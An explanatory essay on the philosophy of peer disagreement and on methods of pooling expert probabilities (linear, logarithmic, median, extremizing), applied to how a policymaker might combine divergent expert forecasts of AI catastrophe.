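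Much of this dispute does not matter to an outsider who cannot judge the evidence. Suppose she knows only that two equally well-informed people have credences of 0.2 and 0.8. Kelly accepts that 0.5 is at least as reasonable for her as any other credence. She would therefore reach a similar credence under the equal weight and total evidence views, provided that she has no other relevant evidence and no reason to think one person more reliable.

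### Disagreement about disagreement

Another objection to conciliationism is that it defeats itself. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who follows it should apparently become less confident in it.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes a fully general conciliationism, because such a view can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself. Elga proposes giving ground on many other questions but not on how to respond to disagreement. There is a reason for this exception, although it looks like special pleading. A rule that sometimes requires people to follow a conflicting rule cannot guide them, so any workable rule has to exempt itself at some point.

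Christensen has taken the charge with good humor. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he admitted that he is less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, but probably still more confident than it allows. Kelly has an easier time because the thesis of his 2005 paper implies that such disagreement is not a good reason to doubt it. He said as much in the paper, though he found it unsettling that respected colleagues disagreed.

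The charge only somewhat weakens the policymaker's case. Conciliationism could still be the right rule for disagreements about restaurant bills and AI forecasts, even if it cannot be a rule for every subject, including itself.

### Fair and unfair reasons to discount an opponent

People in real disputes seldom regard their opponents as peers, so it matters what entitles them to discount an opponent's view. Under Christensen's independence principle, people should explain a disagreement without relying on the disputed reasoning. The friend who got $43 may point out that the other friend has had three more glasses of wine, but she may not argue that the other friend must be wrong because the correct answer is $43.

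A variant of the restaurant case seems to break this rule. Suppose the other friend had answered $450, which is more than the whole bill. The friend who got $43 can surely dismiss that answer, apparently just because she is certain it is wrong. Christensen explains that she can dismiss it because she has used a much more reliable kind of reasoning than mental arithmetic, namely that a share cannot exceed the total, and has good reason to think the other friend skipped this check.

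Few opinions about AI catastrophe fail such a simple check. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% fail because no evidence could change them, but 0.12% and 20% both pass. A skeptic violates the independence principle by inferring that concerned researchers have poor judgment because takeover is a silly idea. A concerned researcher also violates it by inferring that skeptics are in denial because the danger is obvious. Cowen's suggestion that stories of destruction are easier to tell is a fairer kind of reason, since people can investigate it without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

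### When opponents disagree about everything nearby

Elga argues that people can hold the equal weight view without suspending judgment on every question that divides their thoughtful friends, because in most heated disputes the two sides have no reason to count each other as peers.

Elga's example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even if she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. Ann therefore does not count Beth as a peer on this subject, and the equal weight view does not require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as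 her own.

Elga argues that Ann would have too little left to judge Beth by if she treated all these questions as one large dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of them, as an objector might say she should. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she would need the views she has set aside to decide whether mathematical ability predicts good moral judgment. She would therefore have no neutral basis for calling Beth a peer or for denying that she is one.

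Kelly finds it strange that the order in which Ann learns about Beth's views should matter, since she ends up knowing the same things about Beth either way. Suppose Ann first learned about the many moral questions on which she and Beth agree, and came to regard Beth as a peer. Under Elga's argument about the horse races, Ann could not then demote Beth because of disagreements that emerged later. If Ann had learned of the disagreements first, she could have kept her own views.

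The dispute over AI takeover resembles Ann and Beth's in some ways. Christiano and Klainerman disagree about whether AI systems can soon take over AI research, and Alexander and Cowen disagree about whether past species or past inventions are the better comparison. By Elga's reasoning, a concerned researcher who thinks a skeptic is wrong on all such points has grounds to expect the skeptic to be wrong about takeover too, and the skeptic can reason the same way about the researcher. This may help explain why the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still disagreed so much after their debate.

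But the two camps disagree less deeply than Ann and Beth do in Elga's example. Many of the related questions about AI are factual, and some will have answers within a few years, including whether AI systems can do the ordinary work of AI researchers. People who disagree about takeover can also agree on how to tell whether a computer program works or a forecast came true. Elga says that when two people share much of their outlook, the equal weight view requires them to give each other's opinions significant weight. Members of the two camps therefore have less excuse than Ann and Beth for leaving their opinions unchanged, though more than the two friends with the restaurant bill.

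None of this lets the policymaker dismiss either camp. Ann can discount Beth's view because Ann has her own opinions about souls and rights, but a policymaker with no settled opinion about automated research or the right historical comparison has no such basis for discounting either side.

### Choosing between experts as a novice

She may still have other ways to tell which camp is more reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who cannot use opinions of her own in a field can justifiably trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence:

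- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by others, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman accepts that a novice usually cannot judge technical arguments directly, but thinks the novice can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, that suggests the first knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates poorly. On AI takeover, both camps include practiced public speakers with answers to the usual objections, so the policymaker will learn little from watching them argue.

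An outsider can more easily find out how many experts are on each side. But Goldman concludes that numbers count only to the extent that the experts' opinions are at least partly independent, since a guru's opinion becomes no more credible when obedient followers repeat it. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle behind this argument but agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea. Levy adds that scientists constantly and properly rely on one another, so only someone with expertise in the field can tell whether they do so too much. In any case, the surveys of AI researchers show a wide spread of opinion, with no consensus for an outsider to follow.

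Credentials help an outsider even less in deciding which expert to believe. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and now hold opposite views about the danger of AI takeover. They won the award for their work on neural networks, and no comparable award exists for forecasting what such systems will do to humanity.

Experts' interests are better evidence of bias in some fields than in others. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Shareholders in AI companies have a similar reason to play down the danger, which makes a warning from inside a company harder to dismiss. But a warning can also advertise how powerful a company's product is, and safety researchers' funding depends on other people taking the risk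 seriously. A policymaker can therefore use interests to discount particular individuals, but hardly a whole camp.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only specialists can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction on the day by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. The policymaker can't check forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 this way, but she can check shorter-range forecasts about AI and consider how far skill at those is evidence of skill at longer-range ones.

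Levy concludes more broadly that novices use these criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, and that the criteria cannot help someone whose initial trust is misplaced. A minister who trusts the heads of AI companies and one who trusts academic critics of the industry could both apply Goldman's list carefully and end up in different camps. The policymaker therefore has reason not to rely heavily on her first impression of who is credible. Until she has better evidence about each camp's accuracy, she should give both substantial weight.

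### The same evidence, different starting points

Suppose the two camps have shared all their evidence and agree on how strongly each piece supports catastrophe. They could still disagree if they started with different priors, the credences they had before seeing the evidence. If the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study multiplied their prior odds by the same likelihood ratios, those prior odds must have differed by a factor of about 200. With a combined likelihood ratio of 10, priors of about 2.4% and 0.012% would have risen to the groups' 20% and 0.12%.

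Whether either group has made a mistake then depends on whether rationality allows more than one prior. The uniqueness thesis is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in any claim, and permissivism is the view that it can support several. Kelly rejects the uniqueness thesis and finds it especially implausible for precise credences. If 0.7 is a reasonable response to some evidence, a slightly lower number is surely reasonable too, and two people who hold these credences might both be right to keep them. Kelly notes that even Bayesians who place strict limits on rational priors usually allow more than one.

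Christensen doubts that permissivism can justify keeping one's view despite disagreement when a lot is at stake. In his example, two doctors with the same evidence disagree about which of two theories explains a patient's symptoms. The first is 65% confident in a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the second is 35% confident in it. Christensen argues that the first doctor would be wrong to order the treatment while admitting that the second's estimate is just as well supported. If the second doctor's way of weighing evidence leads to accurate beliefs just as often, the first has no reason to favor their own in this case.

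The policymaker is in a similar position. She wants to know how likely catastrophe is, and learning that both camps are rational would not tell her. If the uniqueness thesis is true, at least one camp has misjudged the evidence, and she does not know which. If almost any prior is permissible, a camp's final figure reflects its members' priors as well as what they know. In that case, she would do better to ask experts how much a particular finding should multiply anyone's odds of catastrophe, and apply the answer to her own prior.

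A theorem seems to show that the camps should not be able to disagree. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and update by Bayes' theorem, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two have learned different things. Common knowledge means that both people know both credences, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

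The proof uses the rule behind Yudkowsky's witch-trial example, that a credence must equal the average of one's possible later credences. Suppose it is common knowledge that Carol's credence is 20% and Dan's is 5%. Any private information Carol could have that fits the common knowledge would leave her at 20%, so the average over all those possibilities is also 20%. Someone with her prior who knew only the common knowledge would therefore have a credence of 20%. By the same argument, someone with Dan's prior who knew only the common knowledge would have a credence of 5%. But Carol and Dan have the same prior, so these credences cannot both be right.

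The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still disagreed widely after ample opportunity to learn each other's views, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions does not hold for them. They may have different priors, some of them may not update as Bayes' theorem requires, or they may doubt each other's honesty or reasoning. The theorem does not show which of these is true, or that people ought to have the same prior.

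Agreement also would not mean that the experts had found the best answer. Suppose Carol and Dan each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. Both give a 50% chance that the coins match, and telling each other that number would never change it. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins matched.

### Two effects on a credence

Disagreement can shift an estimate and also make it less certain, as one of Christensen's examples shows. If my watch reads 4:10 and my friend's identical watch reads 4:20, I should think it is about 4:15. I should also trust both watches less and take more seriously the possibility that it is 4:05 or 4:30.

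For a single probability, though, someone who trusts a line of reasoning less should move back toward the credence they would have without it. Suppose a person would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% on general grounds, but a detailed argument has led them to either 0.1% or 90%. The table shows their new credence if they take a simple average with a peer whose credence is 20%, and if they instead conclude only that their argument has a 20% chance of being worthless.

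| Credence before | After averaging with a peer at 20% | After losing some trust in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 55% | 73% |

Both effects raise the very low credence and lower the very high one. The loss of trust raises the low credence from 0.1% to about 1.1% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%). A modest doubt about the argument multiplies the estimate by eleven because nearly all of the resulting risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The same doubt lowers the high estimate by less than a fifth.

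This supports the LessWrong commenter who thought uncertainty should move optimists and pessimists in opposite directions, though the effect depends on the numbers. If the person's general grounds supported a probability of only one in a million, losing trust in the argument would slightly lower the 0.1%. Kelly suggests that evenly balanced opinions push people toward agnosticism, which is a credence of 0.5 on Kelly's scale, but for AI catastrophe the credence to fall back on need not be near 50%.

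The same arithmetic applies to a policymaker who took her estimate from someone else. If she got 0.12% from a skeptical adviser and then learns that equally qualified people say 20%, she should raise her estimate, both because of their figure and because she now has less reason to rely on the adviser. If she got 20% from a concerned adviser, she should lower it. But if she started at 5%, the direction depends on how she averages the two figures. Averaging 0.12% and 20% as percentages gives about 10%, which would raise her estimate, while averaging them in log-odds and converting back gives 1.7%, which would lower it.

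## Averaging the camps: linear and logarithmic pools

A policymaker who gives both camps substantial weight still has to combine their figures into one estimate. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate between two groups, one at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The combined estimate varies by a factor of about six depending on which kind of average she uses.

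*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the methods available at the time, focusing on how to form a consensus within a group and how to help someone make use of experts. The policymaker needs the second. She wants an accurate estimate, and a method that treats every committee member fairly may not give her one.

### Three ways to average

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. If the experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and their weights are w₁ to wₙ, which add up to 1, the pooled probability is

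p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool is the weighted average of their log-odds,

L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

turned back into a probability by p = e^L/(1 + e^L). With two equally weighted experts, this amounts to multiplying their odds together and taking the square root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if there is an even number of answers.

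Suppose that each camp gets a weight of one half, since the policymaker does not yet know whether either has earned more. The linear pool is

½ × 20% + ½ × 0.12% = 10% + 0.06% = 10.06%

The logarithmic pool takes more steps:

- The concerned camp's odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and its log-odds are −1.386.
- The skeptical camp's odds are 0.0012/0.9988 = 0.0012014, and its log-odds are −6.724.
- The average of the log-odds is (−1.386 − 6.724)/2 = −4.055.
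- This corresponds to odds of e^(−4.055) = 0.01733, or about 1 to 58.
- The pooled probability is 0.01733/1.01733 = 1.70%.

The median of the two figures is also 10.06%, but only because there are two of them. If eleven people said 20% and ten said 0.12%, the median would be 20%. If one of the eleven then switched to 0.12%, the median would drop to 0.12%. The median is therefore a poor summary of a group split into two clusters of similar size.

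### What happens as the gap widens

In the first table, the two camps both start at 1.70% and then move equal distances in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, which isolates the effect of disagreement.

| Skeptical camp | Concerned camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70% | 1.70% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.86% | 3.35% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.35% | 7.97% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
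| 0.03% | 46.4% | 23.2% | 1.7% |

In the second table, the camps start at 10.06% and move equal distances in percentage points.

| Skeptical camp | Concerned camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.06% | 10.06% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 5.12% | 15% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 20.11% | 10.1% | 0.5% |

The linear pool rises in the first table because, at low probabilities, a step up in log-odds adds more percentage points than an equal step down removes. Moving from 1.7% to 20% adds about 18 points, while the matching step down to 0.12% removes less than two points. The effect reverses for probabilities above 50%. If the camps stood at 80% and 99.88%, the linear pool would give the more reassuring estimate, 89.9% compared with 98.3% for the logarithmic pool.

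Whether disagreement raises the estimate therefore depends on the pooling method and on the agreement it is compared with. Given the same pair of forecasts, someone who uses the linear pool and compares the result with agreement on 1.7% will say that disagreement multiplied the risk by six, while someone who uses the logarithmic pool and compares the result with agreement on 10.06% will say that it divided the risk by six.

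Neither comparison uses the policymaker's own starting credence of 5%. If she counted it as a third forecast with equal weight, the linear pool would be 8.4% and the logarithmic pool 2.4%.

### A precedent in economics

Economists have met the same effect in a dispute about climate policy. A discount rate is the annual rate at which a future benefit loses value relative to a present one. At a constant rate r, £1 due in H years is worth e^(−rH) pounds today, so small differences in the rate greatly change the present value of benefits a century away. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) used a survey of 2,160 economists to estimate a rate for society as a whole. Weitzman found that even if every economist believes in a constant rate, the wide spread of their opinions makes the effective rate decline over time.

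An example from *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) shows why. If one economist favors a rate of 3% and another 5%, £1 due in a hundred years is worth 5.0p or 0.7p today, and the average is 2.8p. If they favor 1% and 7% instead, it is worth 36.8p or 0.1p, and the average is 18.4p. The mean rate is 4% in both cases, and if the economists had agreed on 4%, the value would have been 1.8p. In the second case, disagreement alone makes the future benefit worth ten times that amount and lowers the effective rate to 1.7%.

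Weitzman took the arithmetic average of the present values, as the linear pool does with probabilities. A geometric average would have given 1.8p however far apart the two economists were, just as the logarithmic pool stays at 1.7% throughout the first table. The spread of opinion affects the result only because Weitzman used an arithmetic average.

Freeman and Groom argue that the right method depends on what the economists meant by their answers, which ranged from −3% to 27%. If they were expressing ethical views about future generations, asking more economists would not reduce the disagreement, and Weitzman's method is defensible, though contentious. But if they were forecasting interest rates, each answer was an estimate of the same unknown number, and the errors should partly cancel. Even if the whole survey held only as much information as 12 independent experts, the forecasting interpretation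 would put the effective rate 400 years ahead at 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Weitzman's method also triples the estimated cost of damage from a ton of carbon.

Gollier (2014) reports in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that the UK, France and Norway were using Weitzman's rule, a way of averaging experts, to evaluate long-term policies. Gollier objects that no social preference within the standard discounted expected utility framework generally supports the rule. Governments can evidently adopt such a rule before economists agree on its justification.

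The camps' probabilities of AI catastrophe are forecasts, so the second interpretation fits them better. But if the members of each camp mostly rely on the same reasons, the policymaker has little more than two independent opinions, which is too few for their errors to cancel out.

### Properties that separate the methods

Another way to choose is to list the properties a good method should have and see which methods have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) both take this approach.

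A pooling method preserves unanimity if, whenever all the experts give the same probability, the pool gives that probability too. If both camps say 5%, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median are all 5%. Dietrich and List question this property for experts who reach the same figure from different private evidence, because their combined evidence may support a more extreme figure than any of them gave.

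Unlike the logarithmic pool, the linear pool satisfies marginalization, which means that the pooled probability of an event does not depend on how finely the experts divide the possibilities. Suppose the concerned camp's 20% consists of 19% for extinction and 1% for a permanent loss of control that people survive, while the skeptical camp's 0.12% consists of 0.01% and 0.11% for the same outcomes. The linear pools for the two outcomes are 9.505% and 0.555%, which add up to 10.06% as before.

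With more than two possibilities, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here it gives 0.48% for extinction and 0.37% for survivable loss of control, a total of 0.85%. This is half the earlier figure of 1.7%, although neither camp has changed its probability of catastrophe. Dividing up the good outcomes instead can raise the figure. Whoever writes the questionnaire could therefore change the result by choosing how to divide the outcomes.

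Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which the same defect changes a probability that two people agree on. Rodrigo and Stefan both put the chance of no rain at 50%, but one expects light rain if it rains and the other expects heavy rain. Pooling their opinions over the three possibilities raises the chance of no rain to just over 51%.

According to a theorem that Dietrich and List discuss, when there are more than two possibilities, only linear pools both preserve unanimity and base the pooled probability of each event solely on the probabilities the experts gave that event. The median is not an exception, because medians do not always form a consistent set of probabilities. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a second gives them 10%, 70% and 20%, and a third gives them 20%, 10% and 70%. The median for each outcome is 20%, so the medians add up to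 only 60%.

External Bayesianity means that updating on new evidence before or after pooling the experts' opinions gives the same result. Suppose a laboratory publishes a finding that both camps consider four times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The camps' figures would rise to 50% and 0.48%.

| Order | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 30.9% | 6.5% |
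| Update first, then pool | 25.2% | 6.5% |

Dietrich and List point out that if the result depends on whether people pool their opinions before or after learning the evidence, someone could influence it by choosing when to disclose the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled by this, and give an example to explain why. Daniel thought it very likely that a horse, Sugar, won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar did win, Daniel's opinion about today's race should get more weight, because Daniel was more accurate about yesterday's.

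The gap in the table has the same explanation. Suppose the finding had a probability of 40% if catastrophe was coming and 10% if not. The concerned camp then gave it a probability of 16%, and the skeptical camp gave it about 10%. If the policymaker reweights the camps in proportion to these figures, the concerned camp's weight rises from 50% to 61%, and the linear pool gives 30.9% whether she pools or updates first. The order therefore doesn't matter for the linear pool as long as she shifts weight in this way toward the camp that thought the finding more likely. If the weights must stay fixed, only the logarithmic pool gives the same result in either order.

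No method has all of these properties. Elkin and Pettigrew note that any rule that preserves unanimity and satisfies marginalization must be a linear pool, and that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it gives one expert all the weight.

### Zeros and very small numbers

If even one expert in a thousand answers exactly zero, the logarithmic pool gives a probability of zero. One answer of exactly 100% brings the pool to 100%, and if a group contains both answers, the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by admitting only experts who give every possibility a probability above zero. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had answers of both 0% and 100%, so its logarithmic pool is undefined unless someone alters the data.

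If a tenth of a panel answers zero, replacing those zeros with one in a million rather than one in a thousand roughly halves the odds in a logarithmic pool, because a thousandfold change with a weight of one tenth becomes a factor of 1000^0.1, or about 2. The survey provides no way to tell which replacement is closer to what those respondents believe.

The linear pool has the opposite weakness, since it hardly responds to differences between small numbers. If the skeptical camp's figure fell from 0.12% to a thousandth of that, the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.7% to about 0.05%, but the linear pool would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%. With equal weights, the linear pool can never be less than half the concerned camp's figure, however strong the skeptics' evidence is.

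### Rival models or different weights

The properties do not settle the choice, but each method suits a particular picture of why the experts disagree.

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases that look the same. One kills 20% of patients and the other 0.12%. A doctor who thinks the two equally likely should put the chance of death at 10.06%, because half of such patients have the more dangerous disease. This average of the two probabilities is called the linear pool, and it is correct whenever exactly one of several models is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log-odds, using the case of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds, known as the logarithmic pool, gives 3.2%.

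Now suppose that two doctors agree on the disease and have seen the same test result. Both start from odds of death of 1 to 9, but one thinks the result multiplies those odds by 4 and the other thinks it leaves them unchanged. The logarithmic pool multiplies the odds by 2, the geometric mean of 4 and 1. With many pieces of evidence, it gives the credence that results from averaging, on the log-odds scale, the weights the experts gave each piece. It suits experts who are each partly right about the same body of evidence.

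Dietrich and List favor geometric (logarithmic) pooling when experts share their information and differ only in how they interpret it. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of reaching the best-supported estimate. That is too harsh for the two-disease case, where the linear pool follows directly from the rules of probability. But their description of shared information roughly fits two groups that have spent months explaining their reasons to each other.

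A supra-Bayesian policymaker treats the experts' opinions as data. If she knew how probable each pattern of opinion was, she would not need to choose an average. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, find conditions under which her answer would match that of the logarithmic pool. They describe these conditions as restrictive. One is that the experts share a common prior, and the two camps may well not share one.

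On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the logarithmic pool was the most accurate of three methods. Its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool. All three gave recent forecasts more weight. The advantage is small and most of the questions were about fairly ordinary events, so the result is weak evidence about how to combine 20% with 0.12%.

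### One disagreement or many

The camps' figures already include their doubts about their own models. This weakens the case for using the linear pool on the grounds that the camps hold rival models of whether AI systems can soon take over AI research. Suppose both camps accept that the risk is 90% if AI systems automate research and seek power, and 0.1% otherwise. The concerned camp's 20% then implies a credence of about 22% that AI systems will do both, and the skeptical camp's 0.12% implies about 0.02%. The policymaker still has to choose how to combine 22% with 0.02%.

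A more useful question is whether each camp is likely to be right or wrong about everything at once. Suppose their whole disagreement comes from five questions, and the concerned camp's answer to each makes the odds of catastrophe about 2.9 times as high as the skeptical camp's answer does. Multiplying the five factors gives the 208-fold gap between the camps' odds.

If one camp is right about all five questions, and each camp is equally likely to be right, the policymaker's credence should be 10.1%. If each question is instead like a separate coin toss, there are 32 equally likely combinations of answers. Only one combination leads to 20% and only one to 0.12%, and the average over all 32 is 3.1%. With more, smaller questions, the average would approach 1.7%. So an arithmetic average over every possibility can end up close to the logarithmic pool.

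The truth probably lies between these extremes. People who expect AI to automate research soon often expect it to be hard to control, and a general trust or distrust of speculative arguments could explain both opinions. But one camp is unlikely to be right about every technical and historical question. A policymaker could ask experts about each question separately. If many experts who are worried about one question are calm about another, she has reason to move from 10% toward 3%.

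### How an average can make a headline

In 2022 an entrant in an essay contest asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe caused by an AI that escapes human control. To represent the uncertainty, the entrant picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The entrant concluded that the best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, much lower than most people in those communities believed.

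That figure was the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.7%, and critics argued that this should have been the headline. They had the better case, because the entrant described the results as possible worlds, one of which is ours. If we do not know which one, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risks in all of them, as it is for the patient with one of two diseases. Most of that probability comes from the few high-risk worlds.

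The method of picking answers also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same respondents gave high answers at every step, mixing their answers with other people's would lower even the arithmetic mean. The entrant acknowledged that the method fails when the steps are correlated. The essay's better-supported point is that a wide spread of risks makes it valuable to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, a distinction that both kinds of average hide.

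### The shape of the answers

So far each camp has been represented by a single figure, but individual answers vary far more than those figures do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction from various causes. The 88 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Among those with nonzero answers, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts gave a median of 3%. Apart from two very low outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one in a thousand to near certainty, with no obvious gap between a concerned group and a skeptical one.

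If answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, the median would be 3.2%, the logarithmic pool 3.9% and the linear pool 14.5%. The highest tenth of the answers would account for half of the linear pool. The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows a similar pattern, with a mean about three times its median. In a group like this, the linear pool mostly reflects how many people are very worried and how worried they are.

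The logarithmic pool is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If one of the 88 superforecasters moved from one in a million to one in ten billion, the group's pooled odds would fall by 10%, although the difference would probably not affect any policy. The linear pool would barely change. But if someone moved from 1% to 50%, the linear pool would rise by more than half a percentage point, an increase larger than the group's median estimate.

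Small probabilities can also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million. Experts' answers may vary less, but a policymaker who uses the logarithmic pool needs to know whether the skeptics can distinguish 0.12% from 1%. If a differently worded question had led them to say 1%, the logarithmic pool would have risen from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the linear pool only from 10.1% to 10.5%.

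## When a pooled estimate should be made more extreme

Any average of the two camps' figures lies between 0.12% and 20%, but the right estimate can lie outside the range of the experts' opinions.

Suppose two doctors each give a patient a 50% chance of having an infection. Each then runs a different test and becomes 70% confident that the patient has it. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median are all 70%. But someone who hears from both doctors should be more than 70% confident, because each doctor has seen only half of the evidence. Each result moved a doctor's odds from 1 to 7/3, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3. If the tests err independently, the two results together give odds of 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a credence of 84%. If both doctors had read the same test result, the credence should stay at 70%.

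Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability further from a reference point, to allow for the fact that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. The usual reference point is 50%, where the log-odds are zero. The pooled log-odds L are then multiplied by a factor d greater than 1:

L* = d × L

The doctors' pooled log-odds are 0.847, and multiplying them by a factor of 2 gives 1.695, or a probability of 84%. If all forecasters start from 50%, the right factor is the number of forecasters when their evidence is independent and 1 when it is identical. For most real groups, the right factor is somewhere in between.

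### What the forecasting data show

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron and colleagues explain why averages of many forecasts tend not to be extreme enough. One reason is that forecasters make their estimates less extreme because they know they have seen only some of the evidence. Averaging their forecasts preserves all of this caution, although the group as a whole has seen much more than any one member. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log-odds.

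The other reason is that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so random errors near either end push the average toward 50%. Suppose ten people would all say 1% if they thought carefully, but one carelessly says 20%. The mean rises to 2.9%. A careless answer in the other direction could lower it only to 0.9%. This distortion does not affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds. But it is a reason to suspect that a linear pool of small probabilities is somewhat too high, even if nobody has private evidence.

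Extremizing has improved accuracy on some large sets of forecasts. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Its method, which extremizes the average log-odds, beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. A factor of about 1.7 is within the range that suited the data. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues) corrected each person's forecasts for systematic over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, by 26.7% compared with simple averaging. Not all of that gain comes from extremizing, because the method also changed how it averaged the forecasts.

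A test on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus compared several versions. All of them gave recent forecasts more weight, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Reference point | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | None | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized by 1.55 | 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized by about 1.7 | 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized by about 1.7 | 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

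The last row uses 36% because 36% of the questions resolved as "yes". Changing the reference point improved the Brier score as much as extremizing had. But nobody could have known the exact share in advance, and the factor of 1.55 was also chosen with hindsight.

A larger factor, 2.5, did less well. On a slightly smaller set of Metaculus questions, it improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it rises sharply when a confident forecast is wrong. Extremizing by 2.5 turns a forecast of 2% into 0.006%. If the event happens, the squared error used in the Brier score rises only from 0.96 to 1.00, but the log score rises from 3.9 to 9.7. The log score is the better guide for someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster, because she would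 hardly prepare at all for a risk of 0.006%.

An extremizing factor that improved past forecasts may also not improve future ones. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve them in hindsight. By the site's own measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident in the period that followed, so a factor that corrected the earlier forecasts would have made the later ones too extreme.

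### When opinions reinforce each other

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "synergy" for cases in which learning other people's credences should move a person outside the range of everyone's initial opinions. In an example taken from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage, after allowing for the chance of a slip, and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96% confidence in the same dosage. Averaging the two figures would make the first doctor less confident because a colleague agreed, which seems plainly wrong.

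Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Two people with credences p and q should both move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This amounts to multiplying their odds. The doctors' odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, and multiplying them gives a credence of over 99.8%. The doctors end up this confident because two independent mistakes are unlikely to lead to the same dosage.

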